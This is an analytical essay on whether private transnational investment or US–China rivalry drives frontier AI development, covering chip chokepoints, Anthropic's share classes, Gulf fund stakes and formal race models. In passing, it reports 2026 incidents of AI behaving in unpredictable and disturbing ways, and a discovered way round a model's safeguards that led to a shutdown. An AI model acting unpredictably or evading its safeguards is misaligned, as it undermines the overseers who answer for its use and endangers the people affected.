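# Does Transnational Capital or State Rivalry Drive the Race for Frontier AI?

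## The race, the owners and the states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and both governments describe it as a contest between nations. Yet the companies take money from investors in many countries, use chips that a Taiwanese firm makes with Dutch machines, and have data centres on several continents. Researchers disagree about whether the pursuit of profit by owners of many nationalities or the rivalry between states better explains the speed of development. They also disagree about whether cross-border ties give governments less reason to compete.

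The disagreement affects policy. A government that thinks profit drives the race can slow its own companies by law and expect to lose mainly money, while one that thinks rivalry drives it will fear that slowing alone would give an adversary the lead, and will want an agreement first.

### The companies, the chips and the governments

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on investors as well as sales. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that both are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars as they go public. Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising revenue.

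80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* distinguishes China's technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok) from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also called Z.ai. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. Most of these companies let anyone download their best models and run them for free. This attracts users, including Airbnb and DoorDash, but brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

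All of them need compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips but do not manufacture them. According to Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, an estimate that rests partly on research from 2021. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML supplies almost all of them. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where ASML sells. China has leverage further down the supply chain because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into chips and other electronics. Each of these links is a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that few firms control and that others cannot soon replace. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points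 out that even the American lead in chips depends on manufacturers and single suppliers in Asia and Europe.

The large cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be numerous. Epoch AI also counts compute by location, and finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An American company may own chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, which gives two governments some legal power over them.

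Some of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Funds from the Gulf monarchies hold shares in leading American developers, so foreign governments profit when those companies grow.

The American government pays for little AI development itself. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. Washington acts mostly through what it permits, buys and forbids. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", and NIST, the federal standards agency, says the plan directs its testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate Chinese models. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, although their interests do not always match the state's. Private money is much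 scarcer there. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. These figures exclude Chinese state spending.

In late 2026 the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by six to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, CAISI (2026) found about eight when it tested a DeepSeek model in April, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it may be growing to nine. The gap looks much smaller on some measures, but a difference of two points can represent months of work when the leading models all score near the top of a scale. In October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported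 a gap of 3 per cent, from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test. The size of the gap also depends on the test used. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on one version of Artificial Analysis' index and 47 after a change of method, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

### What counts as a race

An AI race is a contest in which each party speeds up because it gains from being ahead of the others. A company that would spend just as much without competitors is not racing, even if it is making fast progress.

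Companies race for customers, engineers and investors' money, while state rivalry is competition between states for power or security relative to each other. Companies also race against others from their own country. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and Chinese developers are fighting a price war in a home market with more than 1,100 language models, according to the Business Times report. Späth argues that only the United States and China are in a contest where coming first is what counts. Other countries can get AI good enough for their needs without building frontier models, and their choice is whom to depend on and on what terms.

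Two states can race for decades without fighting, so a finding that trade makes war less likely does not show that it makes racing less likely. Dependence on Taiwan's chipmaking, for example, may discourage war but encourage racing. Späth describes a "silicon shield": so much of the world economy depends on TSMC that a Chinese attack on the island would be extremely costly, which helps to deter one. The same dependence has led the United States, Germany and Japan to subsidise chip factories at home, and China has told its chipmakers to use at least 50 per cent domestic equipment when they add capacity.

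The two ties that matter are transnational ownership and interdependence. Transnational ownership means that investors from several countries own a company. A share can carry profit rights (a claim on the company's earnings and rise in value) and control rights (the power to decide what the company does), but an investor can have profit rights without much control. Interdependence means that breaking off exchange would hurt both sides, and it doesn't require any shareholding. In 2025, for example, China was ASML's biggest market, so in a complete break ASML would have lost those sales and China would have lost access to ASML's machines. One side may also be hurt more than the other. Späth notes that the Netherlands relies on the United States for security as well as parts, which gives Washington leverage over the Dutch government, while nothing comparable restrains China's use of its rare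 earths.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument about capital and states goes wrong because it treats three questions as one: what makes companies spend and hurry, what makes governments push or help them, and whether cross-border ties weaken the governments' motive to do so.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. Companies might hurry for profit while governments help them out of fear, in which case evidence that investors pay for the data centres would not explain the governments' motive. Ties might also weaken that motive without slowing the race, because the companies never needed the governments' push. Foreign shareholding bears mainly on the question about ties, though people often cite it as if it settled the other two.

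### Capital, rivalry, or each feeding the other

The case that capital drives the race starts from the fact that private investors have financed most of the American build-up and expect a return. The companies they back compete for the same customers and staff, so each would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Chip designers and toolmakers earn more when they sell to more countries. A state whose fund owns part of an American developer profits when that developer succeeds, so it should have less to gain from beating it. On this view, the talk about China is largely a justification that companies find useful. El Financiero observes that American developers invoked Chinese competition while going at full speed. This case doesn't assume that governments are weak. At its strongest, it claims that the race would keep most of its speed without the rivalry but lose most of it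 without the profits.

Those who think states drive the race start with what a lead in AI lets a state do. Späth reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Such an advantage is a security prize, a gain that goes to a state and can't be paid out to shareholders. States also have jurisdiction, legal power over the companies, people and equipment on their territory or subject to their laws, and they can use it against the owners' wishes. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the two fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

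This view is consistent with large private budgets, because a government can take part in a race by choosing not to slow companies down. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Officials who believe that will leave the companies alone, which costs the treasury nothing. If the rivalry ended, the argument goes, governments would regulate frontier AI as they do other dangerous industries, and development would slow down.

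In a mixed account, companies and governments keep each other racing. Developers warn that China is close behind, and officials respond by holding back regulation and tightening export controls, the rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. The controls give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, and developers then warn about its progress. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, shows why this could continue even if the US had a comfortable lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

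Part of the loop is technical. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers benefit from following American ones, because they can train on the outputs of American models, buy training data after its price has fallen, and adopt methods that others have proved. It estimates that without these advantages they would trail by 13 to 14 months, about twice the present gap. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for this estimate is thin. But if it is roughly right, American progress causes some of the Chinese progress that people then cite as a reason for American developers to go faster.

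Almost any event fits the mixed account, so to be useful it has to specify which driver, capital or state rivalry, would continue if the other stopped. Events in 2026 have made that question less hypothetical. El Financiero reports that after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing. If the companies mean it, state rivalry now drives more of the race than it did. But they may mean only that each would slow down if all the others did, in which case competition among companies still keeps any of them from slowing down first.

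### Four tests

Motives are hard to observe, and companies and governments both have reasons to misrepresent theirs. Their actions when their interests conflict are better evidence, and we can ask four questions about that record.

1. Do states with large foreign stakes or hosted data centres scale back their own programmes? If shared profits dull the wish to compete, a government with a stake in an American developer should spend less on its own models than a similar government without one. Poverty can produce the same result. Späth thinks no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of the supply chain, whatever it spends, so the telling cases are states rich enough to try.

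2. When profit and security collide, which prevails? Rhodium Group describes one collision from 2026. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the discovery of a way round the model's safeguards led to a shutdown under export controls, and every user lost access. Security won that time. Other cases are harder to read, since an official who approves a chip sale to China may want to please the seller or may want China to stay dependent on American chips.

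3. Do companies hurry where no government pushes them? The evidence lies in what they spent before governments took much interest, and in how hard companies from the same country compete with each other. A quiet government is not always an indifferent one, though. It may have decided to let the companies run.

4. When governments cut ties, does the cost make them reverse? If interdependence restrains them, a government that bans a trade and then suffers for it should restore the trade. If rivalry is stronger, it will bear the loss and pay for substitutes. Timing matters, because lost sales hurt at once and a new chip industry takes years to build. A reversal can also be a bargain with a rival that has imposed an embargo of its own, and in that case the wish to compete may be as strong as before.

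Each question needs separate answers for the United States and its partners and for the United States and China. Partners own shares in American developers and host American data centres, while the United States and China are linked mostly through chips, minerals and the models themselves. If a Gulf state gave up its own programme after buying shares in OpenAI, that would therefore be weak evidence about what Beijing will do.

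## Who owns the leading AI companies

Profit rights, control rights and jurisdiction over a company can be split between countries, as they are at Tencent, the Chinese group behind WeChat. Naspers, a South African media company, is one of Tencent's largest shareholders (Jia, 2026, *Western finance and the rise of Chinese tech power*). The stake once made up nearly a fifth of the main Johannesburg share index, so Naspers moved it into a new company, Prosus, and listed Prosus in Amsterdam. Part of Tencent's profit therefore belongs to savers in South Africa and Europe, while Chinese managers run the business. The group's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the main operations are in China.

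In the AI race, jurisdiction over people and equipment matters most. A Cayman court can settle a dispute between Tencent's shareholders, but only the Chinese government can send inspectors into a data centre in China.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and had to tell the American securities regulator who its largest owners were and what rights each kind of share carried. The listing price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent, worth about $161 billion, and Google held 13.4 per cent, worth about $147 billion, but neither has a vote.

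Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of share, which separate profit from control almost completely:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders, among others | Yes | One per share, 49.9 per cent of the total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
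| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | None | 50.1 per cent of the total |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million for each founder, some as options. Together they hold about 1.7 billion, which is roughly an eighth of the company and its profits, but they have a majority of the general votes. They can't choose most of the board, because that power belongs to the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake.

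Amazon and Google have forms of control over Anthropic that do not depend on votes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs first and may learn things that help their competing models. Lichtenberg describes the relationship as a combination of competition and cooperation. An American cloud company with no votes may therefore have more influence over Anthropic than a foreign fund that holds voting shares.

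Foreign ownership is harder to measure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus discloses only two large holders, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, because investors with less than 5 per cent can stay unnamed unless they are selling. Anthropic (2025) had already named some foreign investors when it raised $13 billion in September 2025, including the Scottish asset manager Baillie Gifford, a Canadian teachers' pension fund and GIC, a sovereign wealth fund of Singapore. GIC has since brought its total investment to more than $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

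The three parts of ownership, which are profit, votes and jurisdiction, are less scattered at Anthropic than at Tencent. Some of the profit goes to Singapore, Scotland, Canada, Taiwan and the Gulf, but the founders hold most of the votes. The United States has jurisdiction over the company because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco.

### The Gulf funds

MGX, based in Abu Dhabi in the UAE, is the largest Gulf investor in frontier AI. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 launched it in 2024. MGX owns stakes in three competing American developers (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) traces its purchases round by round, and NDTV gives the month of each. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, has invested in two of the same developers. The main Saudi purchase is a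 $3 billion investment in xAI by HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign fund (Semafor, *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026).

| Investor | Developer | Known purchases | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | Anthropic | Already an owner when it co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026; joined a $65 billion round in May; bought more at the listing | Varghese |
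| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026, after several earlier investments | Varghese |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 | NDTV |
| QIA | Anthropic and xAI | Joined the same xAI round; sums not given | Semafor |
| HUMAIN | xAI | $3 billion, announced in February 2026 and since converted into shares of SpaceX, which merged with xAI | Semafor |

Most of the sums in the table are for whole funding rounds, of which MGX contributed only part. Its stake in Anthropic, however, must be between 1.5 and 5 per cent. An MGX spokesperson put the fund's paper gain at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 per cent of the company, so Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares, which were worth about $1.3 trillion at that price. The gain alone is 1.5 per cent of that, and MGX's stake is worth more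 because it also includes whatever the fund paid. If the stake were 5 per cent or more, MGX would have been named in the prospectus.

In 2026 MGX closed a fund of $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, and it plans to invest around $10 billion a year. These sums are large for one investor but small compared with the $416.6 billion that AI companies had already raised in 2026 when NDTV reported the fund's closing. Larger claims about Gulf money need care. ServerNews' *OpenAI готовит крупнейший в своей истории раунд финансирования на $50 млрд* cites an estimate that sovereign wealth funds took part in AI venture deals worth $46 billion in the first nine months of 2025, almost half of all such investment. That figure counts the full value of every deal a fund joined, including other investors' money.

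Anthropic at first refused money from the region on security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. Semafor does not explain the reversal, but reports that the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by June 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. The company's May policy paper argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, but did not mention that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company.

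If Biddle's worry is that Abu Dhabi could steer Anthropic, a stake of a few per cent gives it little power to do so, because the founders have most of the votes. A company that expects to need more money does have a reason to keep a rich investor content, but this gives the investor less influence than a board seat would. The moral objection remains, since the monarchy profits whether or not it has any votes. Anthropic had a stated security reason to refuse the money but took it anyway, which is some evidence that its need for capital outweighs such worries when the two conflict. But it could also have decided that American leadership in AI justified accepting a few unwelcome shareholders.

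### OpenAI and the reports of an Emirati lead

OpenAI is not listed and has put off going public until at least 2027, so it publishes much less about its owners. When it reorganised in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would own about 27 per cent and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints its board, about 26 per cent. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led a $40 billion funding round that year and said in December that it owned about 11 per cent. That is a much larger share than any foreign fund has in Anthropic.

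These percentages are out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, so the new shares made up about 14 per cent of the company. The percentage held by an existing owner who bought none of them would have fallen by about a seventh.

In the autumn, reports spread that Emirati investors would lead OpenAI's next funding round. The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reported that several funds, including MGX, had discussed investing up to $10 billion in total. OpenAI had not yet chosen a lead investor and was offering the shares at a price it had set itself. On 6 November, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed reports that a group of Emirati investors would probably be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the American firm Coatue were each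 discussing hundreds of millions. A day later, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed the first part of the round with investments from MGX and SoftBank, but did not give the amounts.

The round therefore certainly included Emirati money, which may well have been the largest part, though the report of the closing doesn't confirm this. Even an investor that supplied the full $10 billion would get only about 0.8 per cent of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

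The money mattered more because it came as investors were becoming more cautious and OpenAI was lowering its targets, which had originally been up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. When other investors hold back, a fund with cash and a long horizon can determine whether a company raises what it planned to, even if the fund's share of the company stays tiny. So even if the race runs on private capital, some of the capital that companies need most when investors are cautious belongs to a state.

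### An investor that is also a state

Sovereign wealth funds don't clearly support either side of the dispute over whether capital or state rivalry drives the race. MGX, for example, invests across borders in search of a return, but a government backs it.

In many ways MGX behaves like any other large investor. It has raised money from institutions in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, whereas a traditional Gulf fund mostly invests its own government's wealth. It has bought into three competing developers, so it does not need any particular one to win. It also earns money from dealings between them, because it holds shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI and rents chips to Anthropic. As a fund manager would, MGX's spokesperson explained its repeated purchases of Anthropic shares by citing the average price it had been able to get.

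But MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the official who advises the country's leaders on threats sees the accounts of a fund with shares in three frontier developers. Royal chairmen are common in Gulf business, so his post does not prove that every purchase serves a security purpose. MGX is also central to Abu Dhabi's plan to use its oil wealth to gain a position in new technology. In France, it is working with Mistral, a French AI developer, and Bpifrance, a state investment bank, to build data centres in which Mistral would have priority.

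HUMAIN's purchase looks more like state policy. When it bought $3 billion of xAI shares, the two companies already planned to develop a data centre in Saudi Arabia and to offer xAI's Grok model there. Such an arrangement gives a government that wants computing power on its own soil something it could not get from dividends.

A purchase by MGX or HUMAIN involves both a company selling shares and a state buying them, so its terms are better evidence of whether private capital or state rivalry is behind it than the identities of the buyer and seller. A fund that accepts a poor price in return for chips or data centres is acting for its government, while one that spreads its money across competitors and is careful about the price is acting much as a private fund would. On the public record, MGX's shareholdings look more like a private fund's, and HUMAIN's deal has elements of both.

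### Foreign owners of Chinese companies

Western investors also own part of China's AI industry, mostly through the large technology companies. Jia examined 15 listed Chinese platform companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and found that all have a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Twelve listed first in New York and three in Hong Kong, usually with the help of Western banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

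The offshore parent is a way around Chinese law, which restricts foreign investment in many online services. The web company Sina pioneered the method. Foreign investors buy shares in a Cayman company, which signs contracts with businesses in China that do much of the work. This gives the investors a claim on the profits without directly owning the restricted businesses. The Chinese government has tolerated the arrangement so far, although its legal status is ambiguous. Foreign shareholders are in a weak position because their claim depends on contracts inside China and on the government's willingness to leave them alone.

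Shareholders often have little control over the Cayman company itself. Many technology firms issue two classes of shares so that founders can keep control after selling most of the equity. The phone maker Xiaomi, the first Chinese company to list in Hong Kong with such a structure, gave its founders' shares ten votes each.

Jia also lists investors that have held shares in both American and Chinese technology companies. BlackRock has held shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, as well as Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta. Vanguard has held shares in the same five American companies and in Alibaba and Baidu. Baillie Gifford has held shares in all three Chinese companies and four of the five American ones. BlackRock funds and Baillie Gifford also invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, so both firms have backed an American frontier developer and its Chinese competitors.

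The list is better evidence of a pattern than of present holdings, because it gives no dates or percentages and includes investors in Sina, which has since left the stock market. A share in Alibaba or Tencent is also not mainly an investment in AI, since Alibaba earns much of its money from online shopping and Tencent from games, payments and social media. Large asset managers buy many of their shares for index funds, so owning both Alibaba and Amazon may not reflect a view about either country.

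Ownership of the start-ups that make many of China's best models is harder to trace. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded DeepSeek. The start-up relied on the fund's money in its early years. In 2024 Alibaba disclosed that it had bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot. Later funding may have changed the ownership of both start-ups. Alibaba's purchase shows how foreign money can reach a start-up indirectly. An American fund that owned 1 per cent of Alibaba would have had an interest of about 0.36 per cent in Moonshot. The fund would have had no say in how Moonshot was run, and its clients might not have known that they had an interest in the company.

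Jia argues that these links make it a mistake to see American and Chinese technology as a simple zero-sum contest. Western finance helped Chinese firms grow, and Western banks and investors profited. Yet Jia writes that the pursuit of profit intensified competition between the two countries' platforms and fed the political conflict. The shareholdings did not prevent that conflict, and as American rules made a New York listing riskier, many Chinese companies added a second one in Hong Kong.

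### Partners and rivals

Investors from US partner countries own shares in the American companies that build frontier models, but most of the known stakes are small. Governments or state-backed investors in Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have put money into at least one leading American developer, and Japan's SoftBank has held about a tenth of OpenAI. These investors gain if American AI succeeds, but the developers remain under American jurisdiction, and the investors can't decide when a model is trained or who may use it.

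The links between the United States and China are older and more diffuse, and consist mostly of Western funds owning parts of Chinese platforms through offshore companies. None of the larger investors named in the American funding rounds is Chinese, but small holders can stay unnamed, so Chinese money can't be ruled out.

The two sets of links also differ in who profits. Sheikh Tahnoon, who helps make his country's security policy, chairs a fund that gains when Anthropic's shares rise. American gains from Tencent's shares go to pension savers and fund clients, who have no part in deciding whether Washington restricts chip sales to China.

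## How foreign shareholding could weaken a government's motive to race

The argument that shares in foreign AI developers could calm a race between states has four steps:

1. A state races partly for profits, because it wants its own residents to receive what the leading AI companies will earn.
2. Its residents can own part of the rival country's developer, and so part of the profit if that developer wins.
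3. Losing therefore costs the state less than it would if each country owned only its own companies.
4. A state with less to lose spends less on winning.

Spending can mean subsidies, but a government also pays for speed when it tolerates dangers that it would otherwise regulate.

Foreign ownership of the home developer has a similar effect, because some of the profit from winning then goes abroad. Either way, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, so the government has less reason to race. But shareholding can divide only the profits, not security gains such as a military advantage. The argument is therefore stronger the more states race for profit rather than security.

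### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) turns the argument into a proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Bostrom wants companies owned by investors around the world to develop it under government regulation. The present situation is already fairly close to this, so the proposal is partly an argument against moving away from it, for example by nationalising the developers.

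In the most detailed version, a single listed American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Every share carries the same kind of claim on profits, but Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration. Class A might be open to anyone in the world, while only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes. The company might reserve Class C for founders and other key parties. The United States could use the right to buy Class C shares in negotiations, for instance to persuade other countries to join its export controls.

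Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares in the company, and Bostrom would encourage even strategic rivals to do so, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent for any one country. China could then own up to a fifth of a company competing with Chinese developers.

Investors would need to trust that they would keep their shares once the company became enormously valuable. Bostrom therefore suggests that the American government promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Laws and treaties could back up the promise. The company could also put some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that the government could not seize everything at once. The most drastic safeguard would give cryptographic keys to a group of countries and let the data centres run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages.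 No single country could then shut the data centres down, but a larger share of the group, such as two-thirds, could.

Bostrom also argues that politicians and business leaders who own shares have a personal reason to oppose confiscation at home and hostile action abroad. A multinational that builds a mine in an unstable country sometimes brings in prominent local families as co-investors so that they too have a reason to oppose confiscation.

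Bostrom concedes that present foreign participation is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts", and suggests only that it might make those efforts a little smaller or less urgent. It could change their decision if everyone could see that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe, or if one American company were so far ahead that competing was obviously futile. In both cases, though, the risk or the lead would already have removed most of the reason to race.

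Bostrom compares foreign shareholding with the realistic alternatives. If the American government ran its own AGI project, 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have no stake in it, and rival states would have even more reason to build their own. This is a good argument against nationalisation, but it doesn't show how much foreign shareholding would reduce existing rivalry.

### Enmity in a model of the race

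*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the motive formally. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

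A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* teams is one case in *n*. These effects balance when

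*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and *μ* = 0.5, maximum enmity produces a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that to 50 per cent, and at *e* = 0.25 both teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on aims or merging into joint projects. They don't discuss shareholding, and the teams in their model decide how careful to be, not how much to spend.

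Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a way to share the prize through a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If the winner donates half of the prize and competitors value the donation as highly as their own success, effective enmity falls by half. If they instead regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, it falls by only 37.5 per cent.

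A share in a rival's profits should work much the same way, since the loser again receives part of what the winner earns. Bova and colleagues also find that competitors gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, which supports Bostrom's view that a clear danger could make states more willing to share. But Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and that any part of it is as good as any other. This is roughly true of profits, but a state can't give a rival 40 per cent of its military advantage and still have the advantage.

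### Subsidising a company that foreigners partly own

Economists studied a similar problem decades earlier in strategic trade theory, which concerns governments that back national companies in markets where a few firms earn high profits, such as the aircraft market. *Strategic trade policy with interlocking cross-ownership* (Fanti and Buccella, 2021) reports that the World Trade Organization condemned European governments in 2016 for giving Airbus $22 billion over ten years. Airbus complained in turn that Boeing had benefited from $24 billion in American tax breaks and research support.

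The version closest to AI is in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983), because there the subsidies pay for research. Two firms in different countries first choose how much research to do to lower their production costs, and then how much to produce. They sell all their output outside both countries. Each government measures its gain as its own firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy.

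A subsidy can help even a firm that is already trying to maximise its profit, because it changes what the rival believes. A firm can announce that it will spend heavily on research, but the rival won't believe it if the spending would be unprofitable. A subsidy makes the spending profitable, so the rival believes the announcement and cuts back its own research. The home firm's extra profit is then greater than the cost of the subsidy. But the other government has the same incentive, and when both subsidise, the two countries together do worse than they could.

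In this basic model each country keeps all of its firm's profit. *Strategic Trade Policy with Internationally Owned Firms* (Welzel, 1994) uses a simpler model, with production subsidies, in which residents of each country own part of the other country's firm. Each government then has three reasons to subsidise less. Part of the extra profit goes to foreign shareholders. So does part of the subsidy, although home taxpayers pay for all of it. And the rival firm's losses hurt home residents who own shares in it.

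With identical firms and linear demand, Welzel finds that once foreigners own more than a sixth of each firm, each government does best to tax its home firm instead of subsidising it. If residents of each country own half of both firms, each country receives half of all profits, whichever firm earns them. The governments then tax until the two firms together produce only as much as a monopolist would. The exporting countries gain, and their customers elsewhere pay more. In AI, the equivalent would be a slower race and more expensive models for everyone who doesn't own shares in the developers.

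In this model, all the foreign owners live in the rival country, though most of the known foreign stakes in American developers belong to investors from partner countries. Some of the benefit of an American subsidy would still go abroad, so Washington would have less reason to pay it. But a Gulf fund's stake in Anthropic gives China no share of the profits, and so no reason to race less.

Dick (1993), in *Strategic Trade-Policy and Welfare*, estimated the effect for American industries. Actual cross-ownership reduced the average optimal export subsidy by 47 per cent compared with the basic model. Where cross-ownership was especially high and workers earned relatively little above what they could get elsewhere, the subsidy fell to less than a seventh. This is the best evidence that ordinary levels of foreign ownership can matter. But Dick calculated which subsidies would have been best for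 the country, and governments may have paid quite different ones. The calculation also includes only economic gains, not the security prize.

Fanti and Buccella study shareholders who control one firm and own a minority stake in its competitor. The firms then compete less, because each controlling owner loses money when the other firm does badly. Depending on how similar the firms' products are, cross-ownership can also remove the dilemma in which both governments intervene although both would do better if neither did. The closest example in frontier AI is probably Google's stake in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. But both companies are American, so the stake gives neither the US nor the Chinese government a reason to hold back.

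### A worked example

The following example comes from none of these works and its numbers are invented, but it shows how much depends on the security prize.

Two similar countries have one developer each. Residents of each country own a share *a* of the home developer and a share *b* of the rival's, and investors from elsewhere own the rest. The winning developer earns a profit *V*, the loser earns nothing, and the winning state also gets a security prize worth *S*. A country therefore gets *aV* + *S* if it wins and *bV* if it loses. Winning rather than losing is worth the difference:

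*D* = (*a* − *b*)*V* + *S*

Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, its chance is *x*/(*x* + *y*). Another unit of spending raises that chance by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so the country keeps spending until the expected gain from that unit, *Dy*/(*x* + *y*)², falls to the unit's cost of 1. Because the countries are alike, they spend the same amount, and setting *y* equal to *x* gives *x* = *D*/4.

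With *V* = 100, each country spends:

| Who owns each developer | *a* | *b* | Spending if *S* = 60 | Spending if *S* = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost entirely home residents | 0.9 | 0.05 | 36.25 | 96.25 |
| Half home residents, the rest mostly from third countries | 0.5 | 0.05 | 26.25 | 86.25 |
| Half home residents, 20 per cent from the rival country | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 82.5 |
| Half home residents, 40 per cent from the rival country | 0.5 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

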